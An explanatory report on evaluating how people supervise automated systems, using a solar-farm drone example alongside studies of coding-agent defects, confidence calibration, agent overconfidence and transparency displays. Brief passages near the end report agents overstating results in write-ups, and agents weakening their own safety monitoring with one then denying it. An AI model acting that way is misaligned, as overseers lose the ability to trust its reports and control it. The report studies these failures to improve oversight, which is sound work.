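Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. They missed the most defects because their checks were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. One participant ran the tests and the required check, and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In five tasks, participants saw a result that revealed the defect but did not understand what it meant. At the solar farm, rereading the software's summary would be similarly general, while looking for a panel that the supervisor knows to be faulty would be a relevant check.

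Confidence hardly varied with success. In the first three tasks, it averaged 4.30 for defects that people fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. They may have remembered their effort accurately, or finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

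People also spent longer on tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they failed) and typed for a smaller share of that time. Pauses may show that someone is reading and thinking, although repairing a defect also takes time. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed.

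Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, because they targeted their checks and interpreted the results better, rather than because more of them checked. Their confidence did not become more accurate. Feedback on missed faults may therefore be good training, but every participant received it, so practice could also explain the gain.

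A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from six people. Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the extra care had simply worn off, they should have returned to about that rate, not dropped to 9%. Chance or harder tasks probably account for part of the difference.

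The 39% is not a general detection rate for people who supervise coding agents. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, the tasks were short, and some participants checked less because nothing was at stake. The paper doesn't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so we can't calculate their sensitivity and bias.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable. Automation bias means deferring to its recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. They often occur together, but an evaluator can look for each at the solar farm. A supervisor who no longer opens the thermal pictures because the software has been right for months may be complacent. If she opens a picture with an obvious hot spot and still accepts the software's classification of the panel as healthy, she may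 be showing automation bias. Logging which pictures she opens and asking her afterwards what she saw help to tell the two apart.

However, a missed fault doesn't prove that the supervisor was complacent. Suppose the software wrongly clears one panel in 1,000 and each picture takes 30 seconds to check. If she checked every picture, she would spend more than eight hours, on average, to find each fault, so checking only a sample may be the best use of her time. One user in the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues described deliberately checking less when the stakes were low. The evaluator should therefore agree on a reasonable amount of checking before the trial and judge the supervisor against that standard rather than perfect vigilance.

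### Real failures are rarer

Pina and colleagues point out that some operators never meet a critical failure in their whole career, so no experiment can include such failures at a realistic rate and still collect enough of them to analyse. If a drone's software fails once in 1,000 flights and the farm makes 40 flights a day, collecting 20 failures would take 500 working days. The test with 100 reports put 20 faults into one sitting. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's first attempt was faulty in four of the six tasks, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions".

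People who expect faults look harder and flag more readily, so these tests probably overstate how many faults supervisors would catch at work. Signal detection theory can estimate the size of the effect. If our supervisor's sensitivity stays at 1.5 but her bias against flagging rises from 0.5 to 1.0 because faults are rare, she will catch about 41% of them instead of 60%. Her false-alarm rate will also fall from 10% to 4%, so she may seem to be getting better at the job. If she also stops opening the pictures, her sensitivity will fall too.

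The evaluator can reduce the problem by testing more supervisors and showing each one fewer faults. One unannounced fault, late in a long and otherwise normal session, comes closest to real work. If 18 of 30 supervisors notice it, the true detection rate is probably between 41% and 77%. Even if all 30 notice it, as many as one in ten supervisors might still miss it.

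## Measuring whether the system knows its own limits

Supervisors miss some rare failures, so it helps if the system can detect and report its own trouble. At the solar farm, an evaluator could test the three qualities that Steinfeld and colleagues listed: knowing built-in limits, self-monitoring and recovery from faults. To test built-in limits, the evaluator would order a drone to inspect a row beyond its battery range and see whether it refuses. To test self-monitoring, the evaluator would smear the lens and see whether the drone reports that its pictures have changed. To test fault recovery, the evaluator would disable the GPS receiver in flight and see whether the drone identifies the cause and finds its way home by other means.

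A robot also has to work out whether a person can help. Steinfeld and colleagues give the example of a rover on the Moon with a stuck wheel, which an operator on Earth cannot free. Even advice may take a long time to arrive. They suggest counting how many requests for help come from the robot, and how many of its interruptions the operator considers non-critical. A drone that called its supervisor before every turn would never fail without warning, but it would need her constant attention.

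### Before, during and after a task

The three qualities form a checklist but don't produce a score. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) collects measures that produce numbers. In the paper, self-assessment includes predictions, estimates and measurements of how good a robot is at a task under particular conditions. An estimate is hard to check unless it gives the chance and extent of success, the time allowed, the conditions and the standard required. For example, "a 70% chance of inspecting the row" is too vague to check. A checkable version would be "a 70% chance of photographing at least 95% of the panels within 20 minutes in a light wind".

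Norton and colleagues place self-assessment in a cycle of four stages, each of which can go wrong.

| Stage | At the solar farm | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assesses itself | The software estimates a 40% chance of finishing the row | The real chance is 80% |
| It communicates the result | An amber icon appears beside the drone | Amber also means "low battery" |
| The person interprets it | The supervisor concludes that the drone may need help | She thinks it has already stopped |
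| The robot interprets her response | The software registers her shorter route and makes a new estimate | It treats her silence as approval |

The measures below concern the first stage, since whether a report helps the supervisor needs a separate test.

Before take-off, the estimate helps decide whether the drone should fly. During the flight, it helps decide whether to continue or call the supervisor, and after landing, whether someone should check the results. Evaluators should score the estimates from each stage separately, because success is far easier to predict when the drone has finished 19 of 20 panels than when it is still on its landing pad.

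A low estimate also differs from an uncertain one. Software can predict with high confidence that a drone will fail, for instance because the row is out of range, or it can put the chance of success at 50% because it has no relevant experience. Norton and colleagues warn that some of the measures in their collection have not yet been robustly validated, and they call the collection a starting point.

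### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the drones attempt 200 inspections and state their confidence before each one.

| Stated confidence | Inspections | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the estimates into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps. If bin *i* holds a share *a* of the tasks, with average confidence *c* and success rate *s*, then

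$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_i a_i\,|c_i-s_i|=0.5\,|0.90-0.70|+0.5\,|0.60-0.60|=0.10$$

Zero is perfect. Here the drones are right about the harder inspections and overconfident by 20 points about the easier ones.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every confidence threshold. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A supervisor who could pick the faulty report out of a pair 86% of the time would score 0.86.

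The drones' 130 successes and 70 failures make 9,100 pairs. The success had the higher confidence in 70 × 40 = 2,800 of them, and the two were tied in 70 × 30 + 60 × 40 = 4,500. So

$$\text{discrimination}=\frac{2{,}800+\tfrac{1}{2}(4{,}500)}{9{,}100}\approx0.55$$

A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as four sets of estimates for the same 200 inspections show.

| Estimates | Calibration error | Discrimination |
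|---|---|---|
| The drones' own: 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| The same, with every 90% changed to 70% | 0 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every inspection | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% for every success, 85% for every failure | 0.33 | 1.00 |

If 65% of inspections succeed, a system that gives every inspection a 65% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a supervisor decide which results to check. A system that gives estimates of 95% and 85%, with every failure at 85%, is far too confident overall. Once the supervisor knows this pattern, though, she can find every failure by checking the results rated below 90%.

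Changing 90% to 70% removes the calibration error but leaves discrimination at 0.55, because the inspections stay in the same order. Standard recalibration methods work in much the same way. They can correct a system's overall overconfidence but can't identify which tasks it is about to fail.

The Brier score combines both properties by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. The constant 65% estimate scores 0.228, which is better than the drones' 0.245, even though it contains no information about individual inspections. An evaluator who reports only the Brier score would hide the fact that the drones' estimates do contain such information.

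A low calibration error can also hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose the drones give each of 100 inspections a 60% chance of success. Of the 50 done in the morning, 45 succeed, but of the 50 done at noon, 15 succeed because of glare. The overall success rate matches the 60% prediction, but the drones are 30 points too pessimistic in the morning and 30 points too optimistic at noon. Evaluators should therefore calculate calibration separately for each condition that matters.

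### Refusing a task or warning in time

If the drones refuse every inspection they rate at 60%, their success rate rises from 65% to 70%. This small gain requires giving up half the work, including 60 inspections that would have succeeded. Norton and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate on accepted tasks against the share of tasks refused. Refusing 35% of the inspections would raise the success rate to 100% if discrimination were perfect, while refusals would leave it at 65% on average if there were no discrimination.

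The best point on this curve depends on how serious a failure is. One measure in the collection adds up a reward for each success, a penalty for each failure and a separate value for each refusal. Suppose a success earns one point, a failure loses two and a refusal counts as zero. Accepting every inspection scores 130 − 140 = −10, while refusing those rated 60% scores 70 − 60 = +10.

Calibration matters here even though it doesn't change the order of the tasks. If a failure loses three points, an inspection is worth attempting only when its chance of success is above 75%. The drones would accept the inspections they rate at 90%, which actually succeed 70% of the time, and end up with −20 points. If they rated these inspections at 70%, they would stay on the ground and score zero.

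During a flight, the evaluator can also measure warning time, how long before a failure the system predicts it. Suppose a supervisor needs 80 seconds to notice a warning, choose a landing pad and bring the drone down. Suppose also that the software's estimated chance of failure typically reaches 50% at 120 seconds before the battery runs out, and 90% only 40 seconds before. She has to act on the 50% warning, so if the estimates are well calibrated, about half of the flights she cuts short would have finished safely.

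An average warning time leaves out failures that came with no warning. It would also be excellent for a drone that predicted failure at every take-off. Reporting the share of failures with at least 80 seconds' warning and the number of needless warnings is more useful.

### Checking the assumptions behind a plan

A robot can estimate its chances by checking whether the assumptions behind its plan still hold. The drones' route planner might assume that the wind is light, that the GPS position is accurate to within a metre and that the camera picture is sharp. In assumption-alignment tracking, designers list such assumptions and write a small program to check each one throughout the task. The software then finds past situations with a similar pattern of checks and uses them to predict how far the robot will fall behind its plan:

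$$\text{predicted total time}=\text{time so far}+\text{planned time remaining}\times\text{delay factor}$$

Suppose a drone has flown for eight minutes, the planner expects ten more, and the wind check has just failed. In the five most similar past cases, the rest of the flight took 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 times as long as planned, so the predicted total flight times are 20, 21, 23, 24 and 27 minutes. If the battery lasts 22 minutes, the drone would finish in time in two of the five predictions, so its estimated chance of success is 40%. The supervisor can also see the reason for the estimate, because the system shows which assumption failed.

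The prediction can still be wrong, for instance when no past flight closely resembles the current one. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second model that estimates whether the original prediction is correct. It uses four inputs: how closely the present situation resembles past ones, the confidence of the original prediction, how much of the predicted total time the robot has used, and how much of the task it has completed.

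The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger and on a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table, both against a deadline. Some trials included problems such as a noisy or failed camera.

| Method | Charger: discrimination | Charger: calibration error | Arm: discrimination | Arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
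| Original method with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Judging model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Standard recalibration also reduced the charger robot's calibration error to as little as 0.7%, but it left discrimination almost unchanged, as one would expect from the arithmetic in the solar-farm example. Cao and colleagues conclude that their judging model improves both calibration and discrimination.

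The improvement in discrimination is less clear than the table suggests, because the rows measure different things. The original model's 0.774 measures how well it separates successful trials from failed ones, while the judging model's 0.948 measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The two models' outputs could in principle be combined. If the original model predicts success and the judging model gives that prediction a 20% chance of being correct, the chance of success is 20%. A fair comparison would test how well this combined estimate separates successes from failures, but Cao and colleagues leave the best way of combining the models to future work.

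The judging model also needs extra training data and a measure of how much of the task is complete, which is easy to define for nine blocks but hard for an open-ended search. The checks cover only the assumptions the designers thought to list. If nobody wrote a check for a smeared lens, the drone with the smeared lens would still appear fine.

### Asking language-model agents for a percentage

Agents built on language models take on such varied tasks that designers can rarely list every assumption in advance, so researchers usually ask the model to estimate its chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, one agent wrote the code, and other agents based on the same model estimated its chance of success before, during and after the work. The estimating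 agents could read files but not run tests. In one version of the final review, the researchers told them to look for bugs before estimating.

The table gives average predictions, some of them calculated from the reported gaps, with discrimination in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
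| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average prediction is far too high, and even the best discrimination is only modestly better than guessing. The errors are also mostly overconfident, which is the more dangerous kind. For tasks that failed, 62% of predictions gave at least a 70% chance of success, while for tasks that succeeded, only 11% gave less than a 30% chance.

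Seeing the finished code did not help the reviewers. Discrimination was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models, although with 100 tasks each difference could be due to chance. In one task where the code failed, the agent that saw only the description and the existing code gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, a technical setting it could not look up. The agent that saw the completed code found the logic sound and gave 82%.

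Estimates made during the work show that calibration alone can be misleading. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through its tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19, but its discrimination stayed at 0.53. Its confidence had fallen on all tasks, including those it went on to complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate, and its estimates again fell by almost the same amount for successes and failures.

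Telling the models to look for bugs improved calibration for all three, but raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad code, so Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by recalibrating the ordinary reviews, which cut the error to 0.01. Discrimination was 0.58, so that correction must work mainly by moving estimates towards the 35% average. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad code than for good code, which would be a real improvement in judgement, but this result was not statistically significant either.

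Asking several models whether a task will succeed is not a reliable safeguard. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A developer who consulted all three would have received a unanimous wrong answer for about three-quarters of the tasks.

The size of these gaps depends on task difficulty. A model that always predicted a 75% chance of success would be overconfident by 40 points on tasks it completes 35% of the time, and well calibrated on tasks it completes 75% of the time. All three companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Other studies support the general pattern, though. Kaddour and colleagues cite Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), who also found overconfidence in every model they tested on coding tasks.

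*Blind Spots* (2026) also reports overconfidence in agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' predictions fell less than their success did. Overconfidence therefore varies widely between models, so an evaluator should measure it again after replacing the model inside an agent.

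### Training an agent to predict failure

All these agents gave estimates without special training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small language model to state, at every step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. The main training signal was a reward based on the Brier score: 1 minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The average reward is highest when the stated chance matches the real one. If the real chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.04.

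On recordings of simulated household, text-adventure and online-shopping tasks, training raised discrimination from between 0.46 and 0.58 to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, higher than the trained agent on the first two. Long attempts have often gone wrong, so an agent can discriminate well without any insight into the task by lowering its confidence as time passes. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and length, the trained agent's confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with near-chance results before training, so the agent had learned more than to lower its confidence over time.

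Confidence can also separate successes from failures because some tasks are easier than others. Hathidara tested for this by comparing only repeated attempts by the agent at the same household task. Training on live tasks had reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

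Suppose a supervisor's drones always report low confidence over the west field, where the wind is strongest, and high confidence elsewhere. Their discrimination across the whole farm could be good, but she already knows that the west field is difficult and needs to know which of today's flights there are going wrong. To test whether the confidence estimates provide this, the evaluator could fly a drone along the same row 20 times and calculate discrimination for those flights alone, comparing estimates made at the same point in each flight.

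### Guessing and overstating results

Admitting ignorance is a simpler form of self-assessment, since a model only has to decide whether to answer. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes a test of this with 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. A model that always admitted when it did not know would score zero.

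In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the test, so a model can answer many factual questions correctly and still guess most of the time when it lacks the answer.

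The hallucination rate divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, answered six wrongly and declined four would have a hallucination rate of 60%, but only 6% of its answers would be wrong. A second model that answered 20 correctly, answered eight wrongly and declined 72 would have a rate of only 10%, but 29% of its answers would be wrong. Someone who relied on the answers would be safer with the first model, despite its higher rate.

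The two Gemini models illustrate the trade-off. Out of every 100 questions, Argon answered 48 correctly and about two wrongly, while Carbon answered 58 correctly and about five wrongly. Carbon is the better choice unless a wrong answer does at least roughly four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The test covers factual knowledge, so it doesn't measure whether the models would recognise that they had failed at a long task.

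Agents also assess themselves when they write up their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best effort achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. The evaluators had a known result for comparison, but a supervisor who sets an agent a new problem usually doesn't, so she would find an inflated write-up harder to recognise.

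An agent's report can also be false. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during their tasks and that one of them then denied doing so.

The evaluator cannot detect either kind of error from the system's stated confidence, and so has to compare its reports with independent records. Suppose a drone's summary lists 1,000 panels inspected, but the camera saved usable pictures of only 940. The evaluator can break each summary into claims like this one, check them against the pictures and flight logs, and report the share that the records support. Those records should come from a part of the system that the agent cannot alter.

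## Testing whether reported limits help the supervisor

Suppose a drone's software correctly estimates that the drone has a 40% chance of finishing its row. The estimate is useless if it reaches the supervisor after the drone has come down, or if she misreads it. She may understand it but ignore it because the last ten warnings were false alarms, or study it so closely that she misses a second drone in trouble. Good calibration and discrimination don't prevent these problems, so the evaluator also has to test whether the report helps the supervisor.

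### From the message to the supervisor's prediction

Norton and colleagues collect measures of the robot's message and the person's understanding of it. The evaluator can start by listing what the message contains. "Low confidence" gives only a rough probability, while "40% chance of finishing row 12 because of the headwind, 90% from the other end" also gives a cause and an alternative.

The fuller message takes longer to convey. Norton and colleagues divide this time into the time needed to convert the estimate into a message, to transmit it, and for the person to perceive and understand it. Suppose a drone will be forced down in 90 seconds and needs 25 seconds to reach a landing pad. If the software takes 5 seconds to compose a spoken explanation and 10 to play it, and the supervisor takes 15 to understand it, she has 35 seconds left to choose a pad. "Drone 3, land now" might leave her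 55 seconds, but she wouldn't know what was wrong.

To test the supervisor's understanding, the evaluator first asks her to repeat the message, as pilots read back instructions to air traffic controllers. A correct read-back shows that she heard it. The evaluator then asks her what it means, or counts how often she asks for clarification. Finally, the supervisor predicts whether the drone will finish the row.

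The evaluator should compare her predictions with a baseline. Suppose the drones finish 28 of 40 rows, and she predicts 27 outcomes correctly without the reports and 34 with them. The reports have helped, but without them she did slightly worse than if she had predicted success every time, which would have scored 28. The evaluator should also compare her wrong predictions with the reports. If she predicted what the report implied, the self-assessment was wrong. If she predicted the opposite, she misunderstood the report or didn't believe it.

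The supervisor can also predict a failure correctly but choose a useless remedy. In an example from Norton and colleagues, a robot reports that it will probably fail to pick up a screw, and the person stands the screw upright to help, but the screw is too big for the gripper. Watching what the supervisor changes after a report can reveal this kind of mistake.

### Trust ratings and actual reliance

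Before a trial, a questionnaire can measure someone's general inclination to trust people or technology. Afterwards, it can measure trust in a particular system, for example with questions about how reliable and capable the system seemed. To measure reliance, the evaluator has to observe whether the supervisor leaves a task to the system. A supervisor may distrust a drone but let it fly itself because she is busy, or trust it and still fly by hand because she would be held responsible for a crash.

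People's trust ratings are a poor guide to how much they rely on automation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with help from imperfect software. In both experiments, their trust ratings correlated only weakly with how often they followed the software's advice. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which trust in automation did not correlate significantly with dependence on it. Changing the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as it affected dependence. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), general trust measured beforehand had no detectable effect on any objective measure.

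More trust is not always an improvement either. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, point out that a display should lower trust in a system when it reveals that the system is unreliable. They call accepting automation when it is wrong "misuse" and overriding it when it is right "disuse". An evaluator can count both by comparing the supervisor's choices with what the system did, or would have done.

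Suppose the solar-farm supervisor has 100 inspections to assign. She delegates 80 to the drones' automatic control and does 20 by hand.

| | Drone succeeds, or would have | Drone fails, or would have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Withheld | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{20}{35}=57\%\qquad\qquad\text{under-reliance}=\frac{5}{65}=8\%$$

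The supervisor delegated more than half of the inspections that the drones could not do, and withheld few of those they could. Measuring what the drones would have done on the withheld inspections takes extra work, because those were carried out under manual control. The evaluator can rerun them automatically in a simulator, or over the same rows in similar conditions.

Both rates matter, because a report can reduce over-reliance just by making her nervous. The next table shows her choices without reports and two possible results of adding them. Sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory, is how well she distinguishes inspections the drones can do from those they can't.

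| | No reports | Informative reports | Alarming reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated: successes and failures | 60 and 20 | 55 and 5 | 46 and 9 |
| Over-reliance | 57% | 14% | 26% |
| Under-reliance | 8% | 15% | 29% |
| Correct choices out of 100 | 75 | 85 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The alarming reports cut the supervisor's over-reliance by more than half, but she also makes fewer correct choices. They make her more reluctant to delegate but don't help her choose which inspections to delegate. The reports could still be worthwhile if a failed flight is far worse than an unnecessary manual one.

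### A robot that reported its chances

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested such reports on 155 people recruited online. Each person had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, using a map that showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. Debris could knock the robot off course when it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. Participants could drive by hand, let the robot drive or abandon the task at any time. They started each task with five bonus points and lost all five for failing, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for each move by hand. The penalty for moves by hand gave them a reason to let the robot drive when it was safe.

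The software produced each informed report by simulating the task 100 times and converting the results into one of five confidence ratings, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these reports, and others saw ratings chosen at random to imitate a robot that is bad at judging itself. Everyone also did a group of tasks without reports. The researchers also made some robots drive well and others make about half their moves at random. The simulations, as described, assumed good driving, so the informed reports would have been too optimistic for the erratic robots.

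Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. They also gave up more often when they had a report, perhaps because it warned them that a task was hard. Conlon and colleagues call the effect on outcomes moderate and give a Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.22. However, the test result they report implies a smaller value:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{19.8}{904}}\approx0.15$$

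The test also treats the 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears.

Trust ratings for the robot's capability and reliability were slightly higher with informed reports, but neither difference was statistically significant. Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. An evaluator who looked only at these ratings would have thought the reports almost useless, even though they reduced failures. Later that year, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) did report increased trust from such self-assessments.

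To measure reliance, the researchers compared the number of moves made by the robot and by the person:

$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{\text{robot's moves}-\text{person's moves}}{\text{robot's moves}+\text{person's moves}}$$

If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes six, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the robot did all the driving, and −1 means the person did. People drove more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". This shows that the reports influenced them, but not whether they took over in the right places. Someone who drives past the craters and lets the robot drive the safe stretches could get the same score as someone who does the reverse.

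People tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate, which is the most important finding for an evaluator. Adding a poor self-assessment to a display may therefore do harm. If developers follow coding agents' estimates as readily, the agents' overconfidence would lead developers to rely on them too much.

### Adding goals, reasons and predictions to the display

A supervisor can't tell from a rating such as "bad" what the robot is trying to do or why it might fail. Chen and colleagues proposed a model called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency for displays that show this information. Transparency here means how well the display helps a person understand the system's intentions, reasoning, performance and plans. The 2014 model has three levels and includes uncertainty in the third, but some later displays add uncertainty as a separate step.

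| Step | What the display adds | At the solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | Drone 3 is returning to the north pad |
| Level 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Its battery is at 30% and it faces a headwind |
| Level 3 | Predicted outcome | It will land with 8% left |
| Uncertainty | How far the prediction could be wrong | Between 2% and 14%, depending on gusts |

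The supervisor does not always need every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. Each additional level also gives her more to read. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* notes that an explanation can save people from having to guess a cause, but that a long one takes effort to process.

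Early studies found benefits from making software more transparent to its supervisors. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), the software suggested two plans for each mission to people commanding several unmanned vehicles, and its judgement was wrong in three of every eight missions. As transparency increased across three levels, people's performance and trust rose, but their workload and response times did not. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies, also found benefits, although adding uncertainty to the display did not raise trust further. Showing uncertainty is meant to make trust more accurate, so it can be useful without raising trust.

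Reviews generally find a benefit, but with many exceptions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. In most, workload stayed the same or fell, but in two it rose. In one of those two, the difference came mainly from the physical demand scale of NASA-TLX, and the researchers thought that participants might have counted reading the extra text as physical work. Situation awareness improved in some experiments and was unaffected in others.

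In one set of experiments in the review, licensed nuclear operators responded faster to problems when displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing. But when automation ran the whole plant, extra displays of its activities had no clear benefit. The review also reports that operators with such displays detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks, possibly because the displays drew their attention away from the plant. Twelve of the review's 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, so the overall trend is weak evidence about trained supervisors.

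More information can also make people more willing to agree with the system. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised by Pharmer and colleagues, found that transparency greatly improved accuracy but also increased dependence on automation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They had expected it to help most when people had to decide without one.

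The results vary so much with the task that following design guidelines can't replace testing. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe an interface for supervising autonomous satellites that follows best practice from research on trust, but they left testing its effectiveness with operators to future work.

### Does a stated confidence add anything?

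*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested explanations and stated confidence separately. In the study, 131 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, using software advice that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, a sparse display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, a full display also showed its calculations and the conditions it had taken into account, so participants could spot a factor it had missed. About half the participants also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence.

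| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, without confidence | 85% | 72% |
| Full, without confidence | 91% | 73% |
| Sparse, with confidence | 87% | 72% |
| Full, with confidence | 91% | 73% |

The full display helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. They also decided faster with it and reported less workload. Showing the software's confidence made no overall difference to any outcome.

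The confidence statements were perfectly calibrated, since exactly 90% of the "highly confident" recommendations were right, as were 60% of the others. Their discrimination works out at 0.70, better than any of the untrained coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. People did use the statements, but they became more likely to agree with the software without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. When a recommendation was labelled "highly confident", they accepted 91% of correct advice instead of 87%, but rejected only 64% of wrong advice instead of 74%.

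Participants also had little room to improve. They were already right on about 88% of the missions with highly confident recommendations, and accepting every one of those recommendations would have raised this only to 90%. A confidence statement might help more where people's own judgement is worse.

In their second ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing confidence. People followed the software less on harder problems, although the researchers had expected them to depend on it more. In the first experiment, telling people in advance which factors the software considered seemed to make them follow it more and steer more safely than participants in an earlier study. But the newer software also took account of collision rules that the students had learned, which may have made its advice easier to accept even without the explanation.

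Other experiments did find benefits. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey, cites one by Kaniarasu and colleagues in which a confidence indicator reduced both misuse and disuse of a robot. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the software's confidence in each case were less likely to follow its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of those who saw it habitually rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

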